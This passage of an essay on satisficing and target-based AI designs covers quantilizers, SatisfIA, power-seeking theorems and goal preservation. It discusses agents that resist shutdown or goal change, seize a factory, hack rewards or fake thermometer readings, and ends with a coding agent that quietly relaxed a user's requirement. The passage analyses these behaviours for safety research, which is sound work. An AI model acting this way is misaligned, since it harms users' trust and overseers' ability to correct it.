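The second premise is that a proxy is least reliable at extreme scores. Among ordinary trading strategies, higher profits may well correlate with better trading, but the few strategies with enormous profits may include ones that wreck the market. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem, because the proxy works well until the search reaches unusual options.

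*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a text generator produces three outputs and the proxy mixes their true quality with an irrelevant feature.

| Output | How often the generator produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

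A maximizer picks the hack, which has the highest score and the lowest quality. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.6 draws outputs from the generator until one scores at least that high. It ends up with the good output 96% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88, compared with 0.4 for the maximizer and 0.74 for using the generator's first output.

This result illustrates the third premise, that an agent satisfied with enough need not go to extremes. But it depends on the threshold and on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable outputs. If the threshold is 0.63, only the hack qualifies. If the satisficer lists the acceptable outputs and picks one at random, ignoring how common each is, it picks the hack half the time and the average quality drops to 0.65.

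Satisficing also doesn't help with every faulty proxy. *Embedded Agency* mentions the mistake of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain, so the plan fails even for someone who only wants a drizzle. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that weaker optimization does not repair a reward signal that was already unreliable.

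### A threshold does not rule out extreme plans

Suppose an agent has to make at least 100 items. Making exactly 100 meets the target, and so does seizing a factory and making a million. The agent's behavior therefore depends on how it chooses among satisfactory plans, which the threshold doesn't specify.

It also matters what the threshold applies to. The table compares three invented plans.

| Plan | Possible results | Expected number of items | Chance of at least 100 |
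|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine as usual | 95%: 100 items; 5%: 60 items | 98 | 95% |
| Take a long shot | 0.1%: a million items; otherwise none | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Seize the factory | 99%: a million items; otherwise none | 990,000 | 99% |

If the expected number must be at least 100, the agent rejects the ordinary plan and accepts the other two, even though the long shot almost always produces nothing. If the chance of making 100 must be at least 90%, the agent rejects only the long shot.

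The threshold can also apply to the outcome itself, so that 100 items or more count as full success and anything less as failure. Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent also needs a rule for handling risk, which is usually to choose the plan most likely to succeed. This agent picks the factory, which has a 99% chance of success, over the ordinary plan, which has a 95% chance. Giving partial credit for smaller numbers, with a cap at 100, doesn't change the choice, because the ordinary plan is then worth 98 on average and the factory 99.

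An agent with capped utility is still a maximizer. It gains nothing from items beyond the cap, but it has a reason to make reaching the cap slightly more certain. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, notes that such an agent may obsessively count the paperclips it has already made. A commenter there defends the cap by comparing it with a threshold on the expected number of paperclips. An agent using that threshold would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that caps the value of each outcome before averaging would see almost no value in that gamble.

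None of these thresholds rules out seizing the factory, since that is an effective way to make items. An upper limit would rule out making a million items, but the agent could still seize the factory and make 105.

Simon's satisficer avoids part of the problem because it examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. If ordinary plans come up first, it runs the machine and never considers the factory. Its safety then depends on the search order, which the designers have to get right separately. They could instead tell the agent to choose the plan that takes the least effort, but the easiest plan for the agent might be to hand the job to a less restrained system.

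### Whether the agent would stay a satisficer

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build a successor, might not keep its design. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a maximizer would at least keep its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification unless their designers counteracted the tendency. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with an agent that loves books. If an arsonist tried to give it the goal of burning books, the agent would judge the change by its present goal and resist, because its future actions would work against everything it now values.

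Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A goal can refer to its own contents in such a way that changing it is the best way to achieve it. A goal can also take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. Finally, an agent in a conflict may deter its opponent by adopting a goal of taking revenge, even when this would harm the agent itself, and showing the opponent that it has this goal. He thought the first two were unlikely in practice.

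A satisficer has less reason than a maximizer to resist changes to its goal. Suppose an agent that collects books expects to collect 5,000 with its present goal, and 3,000 if someone changes the goal so that it also collects films. A maximizer would resist the change because it would end up with fewer books. A satisficer with a target of 1,000 books has no reason to resist, because it would meet the target either way. This could make a satisficer easier for people to correct, but it also means the agent has no reason to remain a satisficer.

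Armstrong argues that a satisficer may have a reason to stop satisficing. Becoming a maximizer is a simple change for a self-improving agent, and a maximizer will do at least as well by the agent's own measure. So a satisficer looking for an easy way to reach its target may rewrite itself as a maximizer. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers rule out every variant of this rewrite.

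A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips on average, who enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that after winning she would accept the nine, because nine is enough. Her average is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which misses the target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and get ten, for an average of (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only if she stops being a satisficer before the toss.

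Other commenters objected that Sally needn't rewrite anything if she can choose a complete strategy in advance and stick to it, because she can plan to refuse the nine. That is true, but in this game the plan makes her act exactly as a maximizer would. She can differ from a maximizer again when several strategies meet the target, because she can then choose among them in her usual way.

The example also depends on setting the threshold on the expected number. If each result counts for at most nine, Sally gains nothing by holding out for ten and averages 8.5 either way. If her target is a 50% chance of at least nine, she meets it from the start. And in many situations a satisficer can expect to meet its target without changing itself, so it has no reason to. Armstrong's argument shows that some satisficers would turn themselves into maximizers in some situations, but not that satisficers are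 as dangerous as maximizers.

There is still an asymmetry between satisficers and maximizers, which Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) states exactly. If any plan reaches the target, the plan with the highest expected score does too, so a satisficer is always allowed to choose as a maximizer would, but a maximizer isn't allowed to choose a plan with a lower expected score. Together with Omohundro's argument, this means a satisficer could become a maximizer but not the reverse, because the maximizer would resist changing back. If a satisficer had a 1% chance of becoming a maximizer each time it revised itself, the chance that it had done so after 200 revisions would be 87%.

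The same essay describes an agent that keeps its expected score within a range, such as between 4 and 6. The agent has no general tendency to become a maximizer, but it could meet its target by tossing a coin to choose between an extreme plan worth 10 and a useless one worth 0.

A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the work without changing itself. A commenter on the 2011 essay considers this the more serious problem, because the maximizer may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has met its target. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong treats these as separate weaknesses, since a satisficer can design a successor that isn't a satisficer and would sometimes prefer to become a maximizer itself. Satisficers have one theoretical advantage. According to *Embedded Agency*, the existing mathematical results on when an agent can trust a more capable future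 self cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. But trust here means only that the agent can expect its future self to reach the target, which doesn't guarantee that the future self will stop there.

### Retargetable decision-makers

Satisficers might also seek power for reasons similar to those of maximizers, even without modifying themselves. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simplified environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result to agents that don't maximize.

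Their main illustration is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent, in any of the six possible orders. Death ranks first in only two of them, so a maximizer stays alive under the other four. For each order that favors death, swapping death's value with either the apple's or the cherry's gives an order that favors staying alive.

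An agent is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some fixed way of swapping values among outcomes turns every goal that makes the agent more likely to choose A than B into one that makes it more likely to choose B than A. If there are *n* such swaps, and they always lead to different goals, then at least *n* times as many rearrangements of any goal favor B as favor A. In Pac-Man, A is death, B is the two fruits and *n* is 2.

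The theorem covers satisficers that choose with equal probability among all outcomes above a threshold. The table shows the results in the six cases for a satisficer with a threshold of 3 and for three other kinds of agent. The last agent, which is not from the paper, goes down a fixed list that starts with death and takes the first acceptable outcome.

| How the agent chooses | Orders that favor survival | Orders that favor death | No difference | Average chance of survival |
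|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Picks at random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| Picks at random from all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Takes the first outcome on its list worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 33% |

The satisficer never favors death, so the theorem holds for it. But the agent in the third row ignores its goal and survives just as often on average. All three rows show 67% because two of the three endings involve survival. In this example, "seeking power" means ending up in the larger set of outcomes, which an agent can do without having what we would call a motive.

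The last row shows how the theorem can fail to apply to a satisficer. Its choice depends on the order in which options are listed as well as on what the outcomes are worth, so swapping the values doesn't always swap the decision. An agent that considered being switched off before any other option, and accepted it whenever it was good enough, would be safer in this respect than one choosing at random, but it would be switched off much of the time.

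That drawback may be hard to avoid. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that some learning algorithms are better than others partly because developers can direct them toward more kinds of outcome. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the older algorithm DQN can't learn to leave the first room whatever the reward, so developers can't retarget it to the other rooms. A stronger algorithm can reach those rooms, and most goals then give it a reason to go there.

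The theorem counts goals regardless of how likely developers are to build them. If training reliably produced one of the two orders that favor death, the other four wouldn't matter. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove we will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. They also say the results give no reason for concern in some cases, including aligned systems and systems whose choices are not retargetable.

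Staying alive in a game is also much less than taking control from people. The argument for catastrophe set out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) requires AI systems that seek power over humans in high-impact ways. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the step from "survival would help the agent" to "the agent will probably pursue survival", and finds that the conclusion people draw from it needs substantial further assumptions. This step is especially doubtful for a satisficer, which may already have enough without the help that survival would provide.

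In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents are maximizers, but one result is also relevant to modest goals. Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent whose goal we don't know is more likely to choose it. In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others, so this result doesn't apply.

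Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent chooses between two options. The first lets it eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any of three outcomes, which Tarsney calls "easy to please", is certain to succeed with the first option and has a 5/6 chance with the second. A "hard to please" agent, which wants only one outcome, has a 1/3 chance with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. The two agents want different kinds of power, so no general ranking of options by power can predict what both will do.

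Near-absolute power would tempt both maximizers and satisficers, unless they had to give up a great deal to seek it or their prospects were already very good. A satisficer with a modest target often has very good prospects. Suppose ordinary work gives it a 99% chance of meeting its target, a successful bid for control would raise this to 99.9%, and a failed bid would leave it with no chance. The bid is worthwhile only if it is more than 99.1% likely to succeed. If the target were so ambitious that ordinary work gave the agent only a 1% chance, it would accept a bid with about a 1 in 100 chance of success. A modest target therefore discourages risky bids for power, but it does little to discourage an agent so capable that it expects to succeed.

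### Quantilizers

Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, specifies how the agent chooses among good options. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* (the top 10% if *q* = 0.1), in proportion to their probabilities in the trusted distribution. If *q* is 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to the actions in that distribution.

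Discarding 90% of the distribution makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before. If the trusted distribution takes action *x* with probability D(x), then a quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(x)/q. So as long as no action has a negative cost,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

Suppose the trusted distribution covers 10,000 equally likely actions, one of them disastrous, and *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps the 100 actions that score best and picks one at random. If the disastrous action is among them, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, and otherwise it is zero. If the disastrous action had the top score, a maximizer would choose it every time. To limit the risk this way, the designers need to know how often the trusted distribution leads to disaster, but not which action is dangerous.

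| *q* | Share of trusted actions that the chosen one beats, on average | Chance of disaster in one decision, at worst | Chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 99.95% | 10% | Over 99.9% |

MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. The bound limits both how dangerous and how useful the agent can be. If people would think of a brilliant cancer treatment once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will propose it at most once in ten million attempts.

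*Embedded Agency* warns that developers can keep adjusting *q* in a way that appears to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the table, most of the gain in rank comes from the first step, while the worst-case risk rises tenfold with every step. That is a reason to stop early if rank is what matters, but if only a few actions are useful, developers will be tempted to go further. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related design for agents with faulty reward signals, but leaves open how such an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

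Carey shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. Without one, low-scoring actions could have large hidden benefits that cancel out the hidden harm of the top-scoring ones. The trusted distribution would then look safe on average even though its top-scoring 10% was very harmful. If the proxy can both overestimate and underestimate actions without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

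Using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution is a partial answer. *When to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may forget to account for some failures in the reward function, but shouldn't often commit them when demonstrating the task. A driving instructor might never mention staying off the pavement, but won't drive on it. This works for failures that people avoid out of habit, but helps less with tasks no human has done, because nobody can demonstrate safe behavior for them.

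Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. One agent had to drive a car out of a valley but was rewarded for being further to the right. Another had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning. The third played pinball and could score by trapping the ball between bumpers. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the proxy scored highly on it but did badly on the real task, and quantilizers did better than these maximizers. Compared with agents that simply imitated all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one for which the theory offered a guarantee.

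Those systems only approximated a quantilizer, because they learned from a sample of the best demonstrations. One commenter on a Forethought article about risk-averse AI still calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Many decisions and new agents

Long tasks are a bigger problem than the last column of the table suggests. Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps, and each has an independent 10% chance under the trusted distribution. The chance of the whole plan is then one in ten billion. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses separately at each step could take every step with certainty, and so always carry out the plan. If it quantilizes over complete plans instead, the chance is at most one in a billion.

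*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for choosing among complete plans in environments with a finite number of states. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even though the number of plans grows very fast with the number of steps. The designers still need a distribution they trust over complete plans, which is harder to get than one over single steps.

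Quantilizers may also avoid the problem Armstrong describes. MIRI points out that building a maximizer, which can be a good way to satisfice, isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If actions drawn from the trusted distribution almost never hand decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer's actions will almost never do so either. For example, if the chance under the trusted distribution is one in a million and *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000.

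*Embedded Agency* gives a less hopeful assessment, noting that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two claims are compatible because the bound makes unusual successors unlikely but does not favor quantilizing ones over other common designs. Programmers routinely write software that searches for the highest score, so doing the same would be ordinary behavior for an agent that imitates them. Designers would then need to be able to recognize dangerous delegation and explicitly exclude it from the trusted distribution.

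Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers quantilizers, but only those whose trusted distribution gives every outcome the same weight. A distribution based on human behavior gives very little weight to seizing factories, so the theorem doesn't apply to a quantilizer that uses one. A quantilizer's safety comes mostly from its trusted distribution, and choosing at random from the highest-scoring options offers little protection without it.

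### The trade-off in practice

Developers already use a simpler method with a similar bound. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N candidates and a second model picks the one with the highest score. No candidate becomes more than N times as likely as it was before selection, so N has the same role as 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this method makes the best possible choice when the scoring model is perfect, but it can fail when the scores are a poor approximation of real quality.

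*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection on models that control robots. The system drew one of 75 candidates at random, favoring high scores to an adjustable degree. Without any selection, the robot models completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke safety rules in 10.3%. The better settings improved on this by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Sharper selection picked candidates with mistakenly high scores, and very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and rule violations under every kind of scoring error, and the study describes the benefit of softer selection as modest.

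The theoretical bound here is the 10.3% violation rate multiplied by 75 candidates, which is far above 100%, so it would hold even if every action broke a rule. For the bound to guarantee a rate below 1% with 75 candidates, the robot models would have to break the rules less than once in 7,500 tasks before any selection.

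## AI designs that aim at a level instead of a maximum

A satisficer that has to make at least 100 items may still make a million. SatisfIA, a project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim for a specific value instead of a minimum. The user sets this value for some quantity, such as the number of apples in the kitchen or the average temperature of the planet. The project calls the value an aspiration, but "target" is clearer here because, unlike with the aspiration levels discussed so far, results above it are no more acceptable than results below it.

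The basic version only has to hit the target on average, so an agent with a target of 100 items may make 90 in one run and 110 in the next.

### Mixing two actions

Suppose an agent has a target of 5 and can choose between two actions with expected totals of 2 and 10. If it chooses the second with probability *p*, its expected total is 2 + 8*p*, which equals 5 when *p* = 3/8.

Most tasks have several steps, and *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) extends the idea to them. The agent first works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still get after each action. At each step it then does the following:

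1. It gives each action its own target, which is the current target if that lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with the probability that makes the average equal the current target.
4. It sees what happens and sets a new target for the next step. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the range that is now possible.

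In the essay's example, a household robot shops for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time two times out of three. At the market it can buy three or six apples. The table shows the ranges, and the target for each action when the robot aims for 2.5 apples.

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Action's target |
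|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could walk with probability 5/6 and buy three apples, and otherwise stay at home, for an average of 2.5. It could also just take public transport, which can give any average from 2 to 4. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way along that range. If the robot reaches the market in time, its new target is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, so it buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If it arrives too late, its new target is zero. The probability of arriving in time is 2/3, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

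The target therefore falls after bad luck and rises after good luck, as in the basic adjustment rule. But here the changes cancel out on average, and the household sets the target at the start of each shopping trip, so declines can't accumulate from one trip to the next.

The expected total provably equals the target if the target is within the initial range and the agent's model of the world gives the right probabilities, has a finite number of states and has no loops. This guarantee doesn't make the agent safe. The same essay describes a much cruder method that also satisfies it, in which the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start and then either maximizes or minimizes the total. An agent told to restore the preindustrial climate might then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, even though the expected temperature would be exactly right.

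### When the target is out of reach

If the highest expected total is 10, no plan can average 12, and the proof doesn't apply. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), an earlier report on agents that learn to hit a target, includes a rule for this case. When every action's estimated total is below the target, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and when every estimate is above the target, it takes the action with the lowest. A later version of the rule in the same report first moves the target to the nearest value within the range of the estimates.

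Moving the target from 12 to 10 lowers it in the strict sense, but the rule is more restrictive than most of the human practices described above. The agent lowers the target only when it estimates that the target is impossible, and only as far as necessary. The published procedure has no step for telling the user about the change, so designers would have to add one.

The rule also depends on the agent's estimates. In one of Dumas's experiments, the agent underestimated future rewards and so was too pessimistic about what was feasible. An agent like that could lower a target it was able to reach.

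An overambitious target has another drawback. If the agent lowers its target to the top of the range, it has to behave like a maximizer from then on. The later version can avoid this with narrower limits. Suppose the agent could reach any total from 0 to 10, but the designers set the limits at 2 and 8, the expected totals of two moderate plans. Targets of 12 and 9 would both become 8. The agent could have reached 9, but the designers accept that shortfall to keep it away from extreme plans.

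### Intervals and safety criteria

The project later replaced the single value with an interval, such as 19 to 23 apples. If the interval lies within the initial range, a similar proof shows that the expected total falls inside the interval. An interval that extends up to the highest possible total makes the agent a kind of satisficer.

A maximizer usually has one best plan, or a few equally good ones, but an agent with a target value or interval can often meet it in many ways, which lets its designers favor safer ones. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes several criteria for choosing among them, two of which concern the agent's effect on the world.

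"Disordering potential" measures how unpredictable an agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. Suppose the agent has one step left and four actions, each leading to a different ending. The potential is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no answers to identify one of four endings. With two such steps left, there are 16 endings and the potential is 4 bits. An agent that prefers low values would avoid positions from which it could cause a lot of disorder, even if it had no plan to cause any.

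The other criterion is how far the agent departs from a default way of acting, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. This default has much the same role as a quantilizer's trusted distribution, and designers need to trust it for the same reason.

Dima and colleagues suggest making actions with worse safety scores less likely. They advise against always picking the action with the best score because that would be another form of optimization, with the same risk of unintended consequences. In their formula, an action's probability is proportional to e<sup>−βL</sup>, where L is its combined score on the criteria (lower is safer) and β sets how strongly the score affects the choice. If an agent chooses between two actions that score 1 and 2, it picks the safer one 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 5.

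The SatisfIA team's early experience supports this caution. In one example, an agent has seven days to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The team tried two simple rules for avoiding extreme behavior.

| Rule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the remaining target near the middle of what is still possible | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
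| Keep each day's harvest close to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Harvesting two apples a day would have met the target without any extreme action, but both rules led to harvesting at the maximum rate for two days. Each rule looked only one step ahead. The criteria that Dima and colleagues propose can take the whole remaining task into account, but they require more computation.

### Several quantities at once

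Few real tasks can be specified with one number. SatisfIA gives the example of a climate-managing system, which could suitably be told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. For such tasks, Dima and colleagues let the user specify a set of acceptable combinations. For instance, the user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, so it can't make up for overspending by buying extra fruit.

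With *d* quantities, the agent needs *d* + 1 reference plans. For one quantity, it plans between two, one that gives a low total and one that gives a high total. For two quantities, it uses three, whose expected results form a triangle around a point in the acceptable set. At each step it picks one action freely, using the safety criteria if the designers wish, and up to three others that pull the expected result back toward the set. It then chooses among these actions at random, giving the freely picked one the highest probability the target allows.

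Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, meaning combinations of a state, an action and a next state. Choosing each action then takes time proportional to the number of actions. If the acceptable set has the simplest shape, that time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of quantities, so doubling the quantities from four to eight could multiply it by up to 16.

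Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how many attempts it takes to find suitable reference plans, so they measured it in random environments with one to eight quantities, running 1,000 simulations for each number. The average was always below 2*d* + 1, where *d* is the number of quantities, which is 17 attempts for eight quantities. These environments had only two actions per step, each with two possible results, but after ten steps there were more than a million possible endings. Computation that grows in proportion to the number of transitions therefore stays manageable only when the agent has a compact model of its task.

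### Experiments with learning agents

An agent without such a model has to learn from experience what each action leads to. Dumas tried this in 2023, during an internship with Heitzig, by modifying two standard methods, Q-learning and DQN. Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and DQN does the same with a neural network. The experiments used three small tasks: a repeated bandit task, a boat race on a grid, and an empty room in which the agent had to reach a corner.

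At every step, the first version aimed for a fixed fraction of the distance between the worst action and the best. Total reward rose in proportion to this fraction in the bandit task, but the relation was curved in the boat race. Dumas explains this with a two-step example in which the best total is 20 and a fraction of one half yields 5 instead of 10, because the fraction takes effect twice. Users who wanted a particular total could not work out in advance which fraction to set.

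The next version tracked a target for the whole task and rescaled it after each step, as in the apple example. It was unstable and missed its targets by more than a cruder method that subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. Subtraction is flawed in theory because if the target is 10 and a lucky first step brings in 15, the agent can't give back the extra 5, and it doesn't aim lower in other runs to compensate. But it worked better because it is less sensitive to errors in the estimates.

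*Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, an essay on the same experiments, explains why errors matter more to an agent with a target than to a maximizer. A maximizer only needs to know which action is best. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 10, but the agent estimates their values as 1 and 5. A maximizer still picks the better action. An agent with a target of 5 picks the second action every time, because its estimated value is exactly 5, and gets 10 instead of 5.

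Something similar happened in the bandit task. Early in training, agents began every episode with the highest-reward actions, whatever their target, and overshot it. Later they learned to avoid rewards near the end of the episode, which brought their average return close to the target. They still spent part of each episode maximizing, which a test of average return alone would not have detected.

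A final version learned the upper and lower limits separately. After a million training steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the bandit task and the boat race, but the method did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suggests that the agent learning the lower limit mostly stayed in the starting corner and so learned little about the rest of the room. The report concludes that the method was not yet stable enough to replace maximization. It measured how close agents came to their targets, so it offers no evidence that they were safer. Heitzig then moved the project to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with learning look promising for a single quantity.

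Other research on learning agents uses targets for a different purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) tests a deep-learning method on a motion-control task and a navigation task. The method prioritizes reaching an aspiration level over maximizing reward, and adjusts how much the agent explores according to how fully it has achieved that level. Like Risk-sensitive Satisficing, which Takahashi also worked on, it is meant to make the search for good behavior more efficient. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) proves that an agent that accepts any average reward above a set level can keep its total regret relative to that level below a constant, however long it runs, provided that some policy exceeds the level. Neither approach treats exceeding the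 level as a failure, so the results provide little evidence about agents that have to stay below an upper limit.

### Control, rare extremes and the choice of a number

Hitting a precise target could require more control over the world than exceeding a modest one. In a comment on *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a reader worried that a powerful agent would go to unreasonable lengths to maximize its chance of harvesting exactly the right number of apples. The reply was that the algorithm doesn't maximize this chance and only has to get the average right. The shopping robot, for example, accepts transport that fails a third of the time.

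That is a good answer for the basic algorithm, but users usually want reliable results too. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total vary less. An agent that reduced this variation without limit would have a reason to guard its apples and remove anything that might disturb its plans. The project therefore recommends using this preference only weakly. For the same reason, it advises against having the agent search for the plan that comes closest to the target.

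Another critic said that an agent with a fixed target of a few trillion paperclips might still fight people who tried to shut it down. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem and said a system should refuse such a task, perhaps with a human jury approving its plans. Much of the protection in this example would come from the jury. Heitzig describes target-based design as a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete solution.

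A correct average can also hide rare extremes. A plan with a 0.01% chance of making a million items, and otherwise none, has an expected total of 100, the same as a plan that always makes 100. The project's approach to this problem is to add more conditions. Dima and colleagues show that the probability of an event can be one of the quantities on which the user sets conditions. Requiring the chance of making more than 200 items to be at most 0.001% would rule out the first plan, but somebody has to think of that event beforehand.

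For repeated tasks, the household can also correct earlier errors. If it eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, it can set each week's target at 21 + (5 − current stock). With nine apples left over, the robot aims for 17, and with two left, for 24. This resembles homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature steady. But it works only if the household survives every mistake, because a good average over many trials matters little if one bad result would be irreversible.

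Someone still has to choose the target level, and the project's own toy models suggest that this is hard when the user doesn't know how faulty the measure is. In *[Aspiration-based designs] A. Damages from misaligned optimization* (2024), a simulated agent divides a shopping budget using mistaken estimates of how much a household values each good. When the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about three, the plan with the highest estimated value was the best choice on average. When they were wrong by a factor of about 20, the plans' true quality rose with their estimated value up to roughly the 95th percentile and then fell sharply. Aiming below the maximum would have reduced the household's welfare in the first case and raised it in the second.

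The choice of quantity also matters. SatisfIA argues that its approach addresses Goodhart's law better than satisficing does, because the agent isn't pushing an objective upward. But like satisficing, the approach doesn't help if the measure is easy to fake. An agent that controls the thermometers can keep their readings within two degrees as easily as it can lower them.

For some quantities, such as the number of patients cured, more is better, and an agent with an upper limit would have to stop short of what it could achieve. A related proposal has a similar drawback. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when this is easy to provide, such as positive reinforcement, so that they have less reason to cheat to get it. The essay acknowledges that a satisfied system might "try less hard", but says developers could probably test for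 this and perhaps correct it with a small amount of training. It also warns that the approach would not contain systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

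## Coding agents that settle for less than the specification

SatisfIA's agents aim at a level because their designers built one in. Coding agents have no such level. They receive a list of requirements, and most benchmarks count a program that breaks one of them as a failure. Even so, agents sometimes accept less than the list demands. One way this happens is specification satisficing, which Wang and Zhang define by three conditions:

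1. The agent considers a choice that meets a requirement as the task description states it.
2. It commits to another choice, which does not meet the requirement.
3. It accepts that choice, because by its own premises the choice does meet the requirement.

The agent's premises include what it took from the task description and what it concluded while working. Its "reason" is the part of those premises that doesn't follow from the description.

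The first condition excludes oversights, since an agent that never thought of a compliant design may have misunderstood the task. The third condition excludes an agent that knows its code breaks a requirement and submits it anyway. Specification satisficing also differs from exploiting a weak test, because the agent cannot see whether its choice is correct and so has no score to optimize.

Specification satisficing takes its name from Simon's satisficer, which sets its own standard for what is good enough. In this case, a coding agent accepts a solution that meets its own standard but not the user's. This is a form of goal softening in which the agent lowers a target that the user set.

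### How "preserving" came to allow overwriting

Wang and Zhang's main example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. The task concerns cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries (sets of named values) into typed objects. The agent has to make the library handle partly faulty input by converting the fields it can and recording the ones that failed. A method called "refine" then repairs the result by "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields", which are the fields already converted.

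Suppose field a converts to 1, while b and c fail. The user then supplies a valid value for b, and also a = 9. Under the requirement, a should stay at 1. The agent, which ran on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoned as follows:

1. It considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. This meets the requirement.
2. It saw a drawback. Field c, which has no new data, would lose its original error. The agent wanted to keep the error, though the task did not ask for this.
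3. It turned to merging the whole original input with the new data. This lets the 9 overwrite the 1.
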